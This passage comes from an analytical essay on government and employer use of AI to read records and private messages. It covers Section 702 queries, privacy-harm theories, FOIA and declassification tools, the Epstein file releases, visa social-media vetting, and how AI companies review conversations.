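People who hold the view disagree about the last column. In Posner's version, privacy is lost only when a person receives the information, so the no-fly example is hard for it to account for. One could reply that the passenger has lost her freedom to travel, not her privacy, and the *Texas Law Review* note concedes that the harm is not purely one of privacy. But the agency used the contents of her private messages against her, and a theory of privacy that doesn't cover that leaves out much of what people fear from surveillance.

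The note therefore no longer requires a human reader, only that something be observable. On this view, information has no effect while it stays inside the system. When the system adds a name to a no-fly list, the listing is visible outside, and that act is what deserves scrutiny. The note cites high-frequency trading and content moderation as existing cases in which software makes decisions that affect people before anyone has looked.

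This repair depends on the word "observable", which the note defines to include anything that people can perceive, know or interact with. The note acknowledges that the idea is too broad to settle by itself whether a search is reasonable. Almost any use of a label has some effect that somebody could in principle notice. If labels decide the order of an analyst's results, the student's email might move from page 40 to page 1, and it is unclear whether the ranking makes her observable or only the query does. Under the surveillance court's rules, the ranking would probably count as part of the query, since the court treats the whole chain as one act. But the analyst's justification would cover the question asked, not the basis for the model's ranking.

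In work that the note cites, the legal scholar Emily Berman offers a narrower test, under which government action becomes a problem "when it singles out an individual for scrutiny". A topic label on 250 million emails singles out nobody, but a label such as "probable organiser" on one student's account comes much closer, even if nobody reads it. Berman's test would require looking at what a label records, which the NSA's definition does not address.

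### The harm of feeling watched

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that privacy harm doesn't require an observer. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), he divides privacy harms into two kinds. Objective harm occurs when somebody uses information about a person against them in a way they did not expect or were forced to accept, such as by placing them on a no-fly list. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, with the anxiety or embarrassment it brings. People can suffer subjective harm when nobody is looking at them, and even when nobody has done anything wrong.

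If the student knows that a model labels every email to Lagos, she may leave the banners out of her message or not write at all. The harm then occurs at the labelling stage or earlier. A defender of Posner can point out that this harm depends on her belief, not on the model. She would censor herself just as much if she wrongly believed that the NSA labelled her email, and not at all if it did so in perfect secrecy. But it would be strange to conclude that secret labelling is therefore harmless.

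That reply works better against a groundless fear than a reasonable one. People tolerate spam filters partly because the filters only move messages to a junk folder. The student's label stays in a database that analysts are allowed to query, and she has no say over what they will look for next year. Her worry is therefore about the people who may one day use the label. Calo's argument does not show how often people change what they write after learning of such systems, and we would need evidence of that to judge the size of the harm.

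### Searching by meaning

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, accepts for the sake of argument that protections belong at the query, and asks whether they still work there. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (July 2026), she points out that the special protections for Americans begin when an analyst enters a term that identifies one, such as a name or an email address. The system records the term, and auditors can check it later. But a language model matches on meaning, and can also write and refine its own search terms. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, it can identify someone whose name nobody typed and whose messages never use the word "protest". Patel concludes that a model can get around the limits on reaching particular Americans by reading all the collected messages.

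In the Ohio student's case, the analyst still needed a foreign-intelligence purpose and a recorded justification, because asking for everything with a certain label is a query under the 2023 ruling. But the label does not identify an American, so presumably nobody had to ask the NSA's lawyers for approval, even though the result includes an American whom no one suspected of anything. Patel's argument is therefore strong against the extra safeguards for Americans but weaker against the general standard for queries. Keyword searches already had the same gap, since an analyst could always search for "banners", but a model makes it much wider.

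She sees similar problems with two related rules. Under the first, intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a tag such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must request it, which leaves a record. A model that reads many of these reports may work out who USP1 is from the details, much as models identified forum users in the deanonymisation experiments, and leave no obvious trace. The second rule requires agencies to delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence need. A model could draft thousands of these determinations for an official to sign. Analysts might also keep more information in the hope that a better model will later find connections they missed.

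Patel describes what the rules would allow or fail to catch. She gives no example of an agency doing any of this, and she writes that any surveillance court rulings on AI under Section 702 remain classified. The deletion example is still a problem for the claim that processed data is inert. If a model's label helps keep the student's email on file for another ten years, it has affected the student before any analyst has read the message.

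### A drop-down menu at the FBI

The line between organising data and querying it has already been a problem with far simpler software. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the FBI's Advanced Filter Function let users pick a case file number or a facility from a drop-down menu or search bar, then review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department decided that these selections did more than sort data and "resulted in queries of raw information", and the FBI switched the tool off.

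Accounts differ on how serious this was. The Brennan Center describes a way to query Section 702 data "under the radar", which Justice Department overseers discovered in August 2024 and which left searches about Americans uncounted and untracked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a milder account based on a report by the oversight board's staff, in which the menu let agents narrow queries they were already making. Both may be describing the same actions. An agent who justifies a query about a foreign target and then filters the results down to one American has either narrowed a lawful search or begun a new one. The same question would arise every time an analyst filtered documents by a model's topic labels.

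The surveillance court appears to have addressed this question on 17 March 2026, in an opinion the government has kept secret. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing a *New York Times* report based on one person familiar with the ruling, says the FBI, CIA and NSA may not filter search results to examine the communications of specific people in contact with foreigners. If that is right, the court has moved towards Berman's test, under which the problem begins when someone is singled out.

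Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate's intelligence committee, told colleagues in June that the opinion describes "serious abuses" of Section 702. Wyden (2026) adds that the committee's chairman and vice chairman had asked for its release by 15 May and that the administration refused. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the government must publish the court's significant legal interpretations within 180 days, so the opinion was due by mid-September. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued to obtain it.

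## The view that reading everything serves courts, historians and the public

EPIC is suing for one document, but most people who want records from the US government wait in a queue. Agencies received more than 1.5 million requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in the 2024 fiscal year, and the backlog had roughly tripled since 2012, to 222,328. The law gives agencies 20 working days to reply, but in one case the Food and Drug Administration argued that it needed until 2074.

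*FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) argues that agencies need AI to search and redact their records. It cites the 634 million White House emails held by the US National Archives, where Jason R. Baron once ran litigation. The public can read less than 1 per cent of them. Archivists still check the emails by hand for personal details and other material that the law exempts from release. Records with personal details stay closed for 75 years by default, so the last of George W. Bush's emails will open in 2084.

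Reading the whole collection at 40 emails an hour would take nearly 8,000 people a year. A model could read it for $760,000 to $52 million at the prices in DecoverAI's test.

Reading everything was once too expensive for an analyst to find the Ohio student's email, and the same expense keeps historians from finding officials' emails. A plaintiff can also lose because the email that proves the case contains none of the words anyone searched for, and an asylum seeker waits while a file sits unread. The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *The Declassification Engine* (2023) that the US government classifies far more than it can review, and he proposes using machine learning to separate the dangerous secrets from the trivial ones.

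Baron told NBC News that the problem of searching government records is "simply unsolvable without AI", as quoted in the University of Maryland's *Some U.S. government agencies are testing out AI*. In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, however, he describes himself as sceptical of the hype about generative AI in legal discovery, given the lack of rigorous comparisons with other kinds of AI.

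Agencies have been slow to try any of it. In a 2024 self-assessment, 18.6 per cent reported using some form of AI on FOIA requests. According to Baron and Wilczek, this mostly meant keyword search, removing duplicates and blacking out phone and other numbers. Requesters and agencies still fight over keywords, and one court pointed out that FOIA requests "are not a game of Battleship".

### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

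The search of Santa Clara County's property deeds is the best-documented example of what exhaustive reading can find. Before 2021, California homeowners could ask their county to strike a racial covenant from a deed, but only a handful in Santa Clara did. A law passed that year required counties to find and redact the covenants themselves, while keeping the originals for the historical record. In 2022, two county employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants.

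Researchers at Stanford and Princeton then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on deed pages that people had labelled. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* reports that the model processed 5.2 million pages in six days, at an estimated computing cost of $258, and that the team identified about 7,500 deeds with covenants. On 739 test pages, the model found 99.4 per cent of those with covenants and wrongly flagged none of the others. Keyword matching wrongly flagged 28.9 per cent of the pages without covenants, partly because badly scanned words happened to contain a racial term.

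The Santa Clara test pages all dated from before the 1940s. In the full archive, the model also mistakenly flagged "fair housing" clauses from the 1970s, which forbid racial discrimination. The team discarded any flag in which the model's confidence was below 75 per cent, filtered out the phrase "fair housing", and checked 200 of the remaining flagged pages at random, finding two that were wrong. County lawyers also have to approve every redaction, and they had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants by the time the researchers published.

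The number of covenants the model missed is harder to know. About seven in ten test pages contained one, compared with fewer than two in 1,000 deeds in the archive, and the researchers had found many of their training examples by searching for racial terms. Covenants with unusual wording could therefore be absent from both the training and test pages. Lawyers would look for missed covenants with an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the documents the software discarded. The team did check some rejected pages while training the model, but the 99.4 per cent figure comes from the test pages alone.

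A missed covenant does little damage because courts have been unable to enforce them since 1948. The discoveries also changed what historians know about the county. The researchers estimate that covenants covered one in four of its properties in 1950 and that ten developers were responsible for about a third of the deeds containing them. A cemetery that the city of San Jose owned until 1933 sold burial plots reserved for white people, which complicates the usual account of covenants as a private substitute for official segregation.

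Handwriting defeated the project. The team found no software that could reliably transcribe deeds from before 1902, so it left them out.

### Diplomatic cables after 25 years

Errors matter more when the documents are state secrets. A US executive order automatically declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them, so somebody has to review them before then. The most important of these records at the State Department are cables, the formal reports that embassies send home.

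The department started a pilot in October 2022. According to the American Historical Association, it chose cables because they were digital from the start and people had already reviewed years of them. Staff trained software on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997. The software gives each new cable a score, which is near 0 if a reviewer would probably release the cable and near 1 if a reviewer would probably exempt it (US Department of State, 2024). This method is closer to technology-assisted review than to a language model following written instructions.

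People still read the cables that the software is unsure of, check samples of the rest and watch for topics that did not appear in the training years. According to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024, and people had 80 per cent fewer to read. The first releases included an embassy's account, which nobody had requested, of a 1997 meeting between Madeleine Albright and Nelson Mandela.

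Federal News Network reported in 2023 that the software was 97 per cent as accurate as people. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* quotes Stein, the official in charge, as saying that some of the other 3 per cent "weren't even review decisions". But the figure means little without the share of cables that reviewers exempted. If they had exempted only 3 per cent, a program that released every cable would also have scored 97 per cent, despite releasing everything the reviewers had withheld. The score also measures only agreement with past reviewers. If they were too cautious, as Connelly says the whole system is, the software will have learned to be too cautious as well.

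### Fifty thousand responses about water

Governments also struggle to read the responses to their public consultations. The UK holds around 500 consultations a year, and analysing one can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult, a tool the government built, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

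Evaluators tested Consult by comparing its choices with those of two groups of experts. Its choices matched those of at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to find a match. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number with a maximum of 1, is a fairer measure. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. So Consult was at least as close to the experts as the two groups were to each other, which is a good result for a task with no single right answer.

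The 22 hours of checking cannot have covered many of the water responses. In an earlier Scottish consultation, on cosmetic procedures, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response and left the tool's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. At that pace, reviewers could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7 per cent of the water total. But the Scottish evaluation found that the reviewers' changes barely affected the ranking of themes, which is what policy advice mostly depends on.

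Some 96 per cent of the 50,114 responses came through surveys and template letters organised by campaign groups, according to the Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review. Water companies, regulators and charities sent long submissions, which policy experts read individually. This was reasonable, since a regulator's submission contains far more evidence than a campaign survey, but it means that software read most of the public's responses, with perhaps a spot check by a person. Someone who put an unusual idea in a campaign survey depended on the software to detect it.

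Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* objects that every summary of public opinion determines which views disappear. It proposes letting officials trace a summary back to the original responses, and letting the people it represents contest it. Consult's dashboard partly meets the first demand by letting officials search the responses behind each theme. The second would require telling people how the software had classified them.

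Sorting responses accurately also does not protect a consultation from fake ones. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) relays press reports of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department judged 76 per cent of the 118,756 responses fraudulent, and nearly all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans. An accurate count of every response, including the fraudulent ones, would have put support at roughly a fifth.

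### Reporters and the Epstein files

Journalists who worked on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files leaked from a Panamanian law firm, relied mainly on text recognition, search software and hundreds of colleagues. Ten years after their stories appeared, the US Justice Department published more than three million pages from its investigations of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, along with 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. A new law required the release. Editors found the search box on the official website close to useless.

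The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked five newsrooms how they handled the files. The BBC copied them into its own database. The *Miami Herald*, which had broken the Epstein story in 2018, loaded them into a Google tool for reporters and a platform built for legal discovery. The *New York Times* went furthest, using software that labelled documents and searched them by meaning. The paper's own account, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* (Online Journalism Awards), describes an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the files with citations and compared each finding with what the paper already knew.

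Reporters at the *Times* treat the software's output as a lead and check every quotation against the original document. If an email mentions a meeting, journalists look for flight logs or other records to confirm it took place. George Zornick of the *Guardian* warned that AI can overstate someone's connection to Epstein, an error that could ruin an innocent person and bring a lawsuit. The *Times* team found the software especially unreliable around redactions.

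A BBC listener searching the files for initials, shortened names and places found one of the biggest stories, an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former prince, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. Police arrested him later that month on suspicion of misconduct in public office. This is good evidence for opening archives but weaker evidence for having a model read them, because a patient person found the email using a search box.

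### Why it is harder to find what must stay hidden

The same release harmed people who had done nothing wrong. PBS News' *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026) reports that the Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents and media files in early February 2026, after lawyers told a judge that sloppy redactions had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". The exposed material included victims' names and nude photographs. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* adds that bank account and social security numbers were visible.

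It is unclear whether software or people made the mistakes. Keough (2025), in *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, cited unnamed prosecutors who said the department used AI tools in redacting Epstein documents. That is thin evidence from a small local outlet, and it predates the 2026 release.

Sensitivity review is the archivists' term for searching records for material that they must withhold. Social security numbers are easy to find because they have a fixed pattern. Baron and Wilczek note that agencies have long been able to buy software that detects them, which makes that part of the Epstein failure hard to excuse. Other material is difficult to identify because it requires judgement. FOIA lets agencies withhold commercial secrets, internal deliberations, some law-enforcement records and details whose release would invade someone's privacy. Whether a paragraph is exempt on one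 of these grounds can depend on who wrote it, what stage a decision had reached and what the public already knows.

A reviewer can search for relevant documents using a description of the topic, but may not know what to search for when looking for sensitive ones. Michigan Public (2026) reported that after the Epstein release, victims and their lawyers kept sending the department nicknames, email addresses and family names that identified the victims, and staff ran a new search for each. A nickname that looks harmless to a stranger, or to a model reading one page at a time, can identify a victim to a former classmate.

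The reviewer also has to catch every appearance of a victim's name, because one left visible is enough to expose the victim. If a name appears in 100 documents and the software has a 99 per cent chance of redacting it in each, there is a 63 per cent chance that it misses at least one, assuming the misses are independent. Finding 99 per cent of the relevant documents would be excellent in a lawsuit, where a lawyer who misses one email may have others that prove the same point and can sometimes produce the missing one later. The Justice Department, by contrast, could take a file off its website but could not retrieve the copies that other people had already made.

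Models that can read a whole release make this worse, because the public can use them too, and the deanonymisation experiments suggest that blacking out every name may not hide people's identities. A careful reviewer would have to consider what the released documents reveal together.

Developers also lack realistic emails to test on, because the best examples are too sensitive to share. Lise Jaillant, who leads an international project on AI and government records, told Scientific American (*History depends on records that weren't built to last*) that researchers still often use emails that investigators took from the energy company Enron decades ago. A British government team has tried having language models write imitation emails instead, according to Data in Government's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026). These help with testing, but they presumably include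 only the kinds of secret that someone thought of.

None of this justifies keeping archives closed, but it does make it less likely that having a model read them will be enough to open them. Those 634 million emails remain closed mainly because someone must check them before release. A model could still shorten the wait a great deal by identifying the plainly harmless ones, as the State Department's software does with cables, though people would have to read the rest.

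### Who gains more

The institution that holds the records can start reading at once, without redacting anything for its own staff, and it chooses the questions. In early 2025 an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used a model to read Department of Veterans Affairs contracts and find ones to cancel. It flagged more than 2,000. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* reports that journalists learned of this only because a source gave them internal documents and the code. The reporters found that the tool had inflated the value of some contracts and flagged others that were directly tied to patient care.

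Outsiders have to obtain the records before a model can read them. Santa Clara's deeds are public, but the county must charge for copies, at $4 for the first page of a deed and $2 for each additional page. Buying all 5.2 million pages might have cost more than $13 million, about 50,000 times what it cost to run the model over them. The researchers got the pages through an agreement with the county. Historians often have to travel to see records, even digital ones, because many archives only let them view the files in a reading room.

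Outsiders with few resources can do a lot with documents once a law forces their mass release. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* reports that one Reddit user used AI to make more than 8,100 Epstein documents from an earlier congressional release searchable. Jmail, a website that displays Epstein's emails as if in a Gmail inbox, reported 25 million visitors. But CJR's *In DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* observes that the Justice Department's release favoured the news organisations with the most resources.

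On balance, the holder of an archive gains more than outsiders do, unless the law makes it hand over copies in bulk. Even then, the holder decides what to leave out, and an outsider's model cannot read those pages. WHYY's *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* reports that NPR found gaps in the Epstein release by comparing it with FBI case logs and with documents that prosecutors had given to the defence in an earlier trial. *Inconvenient fact about the Epstein files* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, after several news organisations said records were missing, the Justice Department said it was checking whether it had withheld them improperly.

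## What governments and employers are known to read by machine

Much of what the public knows about machine reading by governments and employers comes from lawsuits, short official statements and leaks, such as the one that revealed the Veterans Affairs tool to reporters. The strength of the evidence therefore varies widely. A case is documented if internal records or sworn testimony are public, and officially confirmed if the organisation or its overseer has acknowledged it. It is merely reported if journalists rely on unnamed sources, and inferred if the conclusion is drawn from contracts, the software's capabilities or another country's practice. One programme can have several grades, because a government may confirm that it checks people's posts without saying whether a person or a model checks them.

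### Visa holders' social media

On 6 March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Senior officials, whom Axios did not name, said it would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025), officials also planned to search internal databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for visa holders arrested at protests.

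A trial in July 2025 produced much stronger evidence about the deportations, but not about the AI. Two academic associations had sued over the government's attempts to deport pro-Palestinian students and scholars, and the court later released internal records. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the associations, lists them in *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*. A diplomatic cable of 28 February 2025 has "Catch And Revoke" in its title, so the programme is documented, but the rest of the title refers to the "timely processing" of messages from visa systems and doesn't mention AI or social media.

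The records include files on five people, among them Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compiled the files, focusing on what the five had said and whom they associated with. The files contain unverified accusations from groups such as Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel. In these cases, officials relied partly on names and claims that others had already published.

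Peter Hatch, a DHS intelligence official, testified that a "Tiger Team" formed in March collected up to 5,000 protesters' names and produced reports on roughly 200 of them, according to First Amendment Watch. Another official, Andre Watson, testified that he had referred 10 to 15 student protesters to the State Department for possible visa revocation, Good Morning America reports. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court in Boston found that officials had acted "intentionally to chill" the freedom of speech and assembly of non-citizen members of the associations that sued. A later order declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. Under that order, the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, courts must presume retaliation if the government changes the immigration status of anyone who was a member during the case, unless the government can show otherwise.

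The US government openly vets visa applicants' social media. The State Department's *Enhanced Screening and Social Media Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2025) ordered embassies to start at once, citing two presidential orders on terrorism and antisemitism. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reports that the department extended the checks in March 2026 to religious workers and fiancés of US citizens, among others. These sources don't establish that a model does the reading. The National Law Review's *State Department Resumes Student, Exchange Visitor Visa Processing* (2025) told applicants to expect slower approvals under the June 2025 rules. A model could read a student's posts in minutes, so the expected delays suggest that consular officers were doing much of the vetting.

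The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* (2025) summarises an October 2025 complaint in which labour unions allege that the government uses AI to watch what every visa holder and non-citizen in the country posts online. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that represents the unions, published a revised complaint in May 2026, which alleges that the surveillance singles out views the government dislikes. The allegation about AI still rests largely on what unnamed officials told reporters.

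*Preventing international child abductions*, an official account from the U.S. Digital Corps, describes how one technology fellow at the State Department built a language-model system that sorted more than 100,000 customer service emails in June and July 2025. The system was meant to find the questions that parents kept asking, so that the department could answer them on its website.

### Immigration contracts and federal staff

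In April 2025 Palantir, a data-analysis company, won $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the award, along with an October 2025 request by the Department of Homeland Security for investigators and analysts to support ICE. The purchases are documented, but how agents use the software is less clear. Linking address and travel records is also different from reading what people write.

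Gideon Epstein's *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (2026), written for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, cites 404 Media's reporting on another Palantir tool, ELITE. The tool reportedly maps possible deportation targets, creates a file on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. This is data fusion, and its stated use is finding people. Epstein also says that Palantir and a second contractor, Babel Street, use machine learning to flag "suspicious activity" such as criticism of the administration. He bases this on press and campaign-group reports, so the claim is weaker than the one about the map.

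There is even less evidence that the government has used machines to read its own employees' messages. In February 2025, federal workers received an email telling them to list what they had done in the past week. NBC News, citing three unnamed sources, reported that officials expected to feed the replies to a language model that would help judge whether each job was necessary. In April, Reuters reported that political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's DOGE team was using AI to monitor staff communications, including for hostility to Musk or Donald Trump. The agency replied that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE, without saying whether DOGE was monitoring staff communications. Neither report has been confirmed, and the government has published no safeguards for such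 monitoring.

### Intelligence agencies in Britain and New Zealand

Much of *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, tries to work out what British spies do with AI. Its firmest evidence is a 2024 statement by the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 that their agencies use AI for tasks from summarising to finding key information in large amounts of data. Beyond what is officially confirmed, the group says that agencies can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

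Privacy International inferred those further uses. It says it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practice and from what AI tools can do. It could not establish which agency uses which tool, on whose messages, or how often. It also cites an extra £330 million over four years for a government fund that invests in security technology, and a cloud-storage contract with Amazon that the *Financial Times* reported in 2021. These show that the agencies have money and storage, but any modern spy agency would want both with or without language models. The group's complaint about secrecy is easier to support than its account of what is being hidden, which is so tentative partly because of that secrecy.

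Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, had access to classified material on both of the country's spy agencies when he wrote *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026). He found that they use AI to speed up slow work, such as "triaging large, complex or unstructured data for further human analysis". Neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them, and he thought both had been cautious.

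This confirms the kind of first reading Schneier predicted, along with a safeguard. The unclassified summary leaves out technical capabilities and operations, so the public can't learn from it whether the data includes private messages. Horsley also found guidance scattered across the agencies' filing systems and some records that described the risks poorly. New Zealand's intelligence statute doesn't mention AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with it. For example, covert surveillance of a private place needs a warrant, which authorises the intrusion rather than the use of AI.

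### Employers and AI companies

The clearest confirmation that machines read private messages in bulk comes from companies that sell the service. CNBC reported in February 2024 on Aware, an Ohio firm whose software analyses what employees write in Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar apps. Aware said it held about 20 billion interactions from more than three million employees, and named Walmart, Starbucks and Chevron as customers. Delta Air Lines confirmed that it used the software to follow trends in staff sentiment and keep records.

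Employers say they want to detect bullying, threats and leaks of confidential data, and to learn how staff feel about a new policy. Aware's main safeguard was a split between two products. One measures the mood of groups and cannot name individuals. The other, for investigations, can name someone whose messages suggest violence or another risk the employer has chosen in advance. Microsoft sells a comparable tool for Teams and email that hides employees' names from reviewers by default. Both designs let the software read everything and protect employees by limiting what managers can see, but an employer that wants names can usually get them.

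In some industries this monitoring is old and compulsory. US brokerage firms must supervise their staff's business correspondence, and they have long used lists of suspicious words to choose which emails a supervisor reads. A language model can replace these lists. Call centres monitor their staff more closely than brokerage firms do.

At AI companies, a model reads every conversation in order to answer it, so the privacy question is about the second reading, when other software checks the conversation for misuse. OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt someone else, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers conclude that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the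 police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for violent content, and the company banned it. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided that the case did not meet their threshold. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed the main facts after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, and later said it had loosened its criteria and would have alerted the police under the new ones. The software had found the account and staff had read it, but they seem to have misjudged how serious it was. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI will also send the police conversations from people who would never have hurt anyone.

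In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system designed to reveal less about individual users. A model summarises conversations without identifying details, groups similar summaries and suppresses groups that contain too few users. Analysts can then learn that many people ask for help with, say, job applications, without opening anyone's chat. This works for studying how people use a product but not for finding one dangerous user, so a company that wants to do both needs a separate way to trace conversations to individual accounts.

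### What the FBI's search counts say about friction

Unlike these cases, the FBI's searches of Section 702 data have been counted for long enough to show what happens when reading gets easier or harder. A search takes almost no effort to run, so large changes in the number of searches mostly reflect what the bureau requires of the person running them. The table gives the counts of queries about Americans from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) and the edition for 2022.

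| Year to 30 November | Every query | Unique search terms | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data no longer searched by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 | Extra approval for sensitive searches, such as those about journalists |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 recorded | Congress requires a supervisor's or lawyer's approval |
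| 2025 | – | 7,413 recorded | Filter tool switched off |

The two columns differ because the FBI changed how it counts. It used to count every query. Since the 2022 edition it has counted each search term once, however many times agents use it, and it recalculated the two previous years to match. Only the right-hand column can be compared across all six years. That column is still too high in one respect, because a batch of 50 terms counts as 50 queries about Americans even if 49 of them concern foreigners.

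The record year, 2021, is a poor starting point because ODNI attributes about 1.9 million of that year's queries to one investigation of foreign hackers, in which the FBI searched for possible victims. From 2020 to 2022, the number of unique query terms fell 86 per cent. The drop from 2022 to 2023 is also easy to exaggerate. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives about 200,000 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023, which looks like a fall of 72 per cent, though it mentions the new counting method. With the same method for both years, the fall was 52 per cent.

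Until mid-2021, an agent who searched several FBI databases at once also searched Section 702 data unless they opted out, and some did so without realising it. The bureau then made agents opt in. ODNI says the monthly average number of Section 702 searches fell substantially after this change and the new approval rule for batch searches. Part of the fall must therefore be searches that nobody had meant to run, and the published figures don't separate these from searches that agents wanted but abandoned.

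The accidental searches may be stronger evidence for the view that the effort of searching protected people. When a search takes no effort, software can run it on private messages that nobody meant to search, although ODNI does not say how often that happened. The number of recorded searches also stayed low in later years, even though the bureau had plenty to search. It receives data on about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets, or roughly 8,600 targets in 2023 and 10,600 in 2025.

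The last two figures in the table are minimums, because nobody counted the searches that agents made with the drop-down filter. The Justice Department told the surveillance court that it had no historical data to check them against. The Brennan Center (2026) adds that in March 2026 the court reportedly found a second, similar tool whose searches also went uncounted. Officials put compliance with the rules at 98.9 per cent in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), but auditors can only review searches that the system records. Agents would need to have run more than 840,000 unrecorded searches in 2024 to cancel out the whole fall since 2020, and there is no evidence that they did. The drop from 57,094 to 5,518 is much less certain, because far fewer unrecorded searches would cancel it out.

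Some of the remaining decline comes from agents' reluctance to search. Just Security quotes a 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, in which FBI employees described "audit fatigue" and said that the paperwork, the wait for a lawyer and the fear of discipline had made some colleagues unwilling to search the data at all. The article uses this to argue for warrants, which would shift that burden to a judge. The finding also supports Surden's point that ordinary inconvenience can restrain officials, although this inconvenience was deliberate.

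### Whether follow-up is now the limit

James Ball helped report on the NSA's documents for the *Guardian* in 2013. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he recalls that the agency had spent billions of dollars on mass collection but could show Congress only one success, a case involving an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The NSA was collecting more than it could analyse. Ball thinks AI has removed that limit, leaving only policy and budgets as constraints. Gideon Epstein likewise writes that the government is "no longer limited by the number of people it employs".

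The opposing argument is that the shortage has moved from readers to investigators. The student cases appear to fit this, since up to 5,000 names led to only about 200 reports, and at most 15 of those led to a referral by Watson. DHS's request for outside analysts a few months later also suggests that people were still scarce. But the team wrote reports on protesters who had potentially broken the law, so it may have dropped the rest because it found nothing against them, rather than because it ran out of time.

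Once officials had chosen someone, they could act quickly. DHS finished its file on Öztürk on 17 March 2025, and its referral letter, the State Department memo on revoking her visa and the notice to ICE are all dated 21 March. An official testified that the law used in her case lets the government revoke a visa for any reason. When decisions need so little proof, a few officials can make many of them, and a model could also draft the files. Criminal prosecutions take far more work, so a shortage of investigators should protect criminal suspects more than visa holders.

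It also protects speech badly. The Boston court found that officials wanted to frighten people out of protesting. A dozen well-publicised cases can do that, and may also silence the thousands of people whose names officials never followed up.

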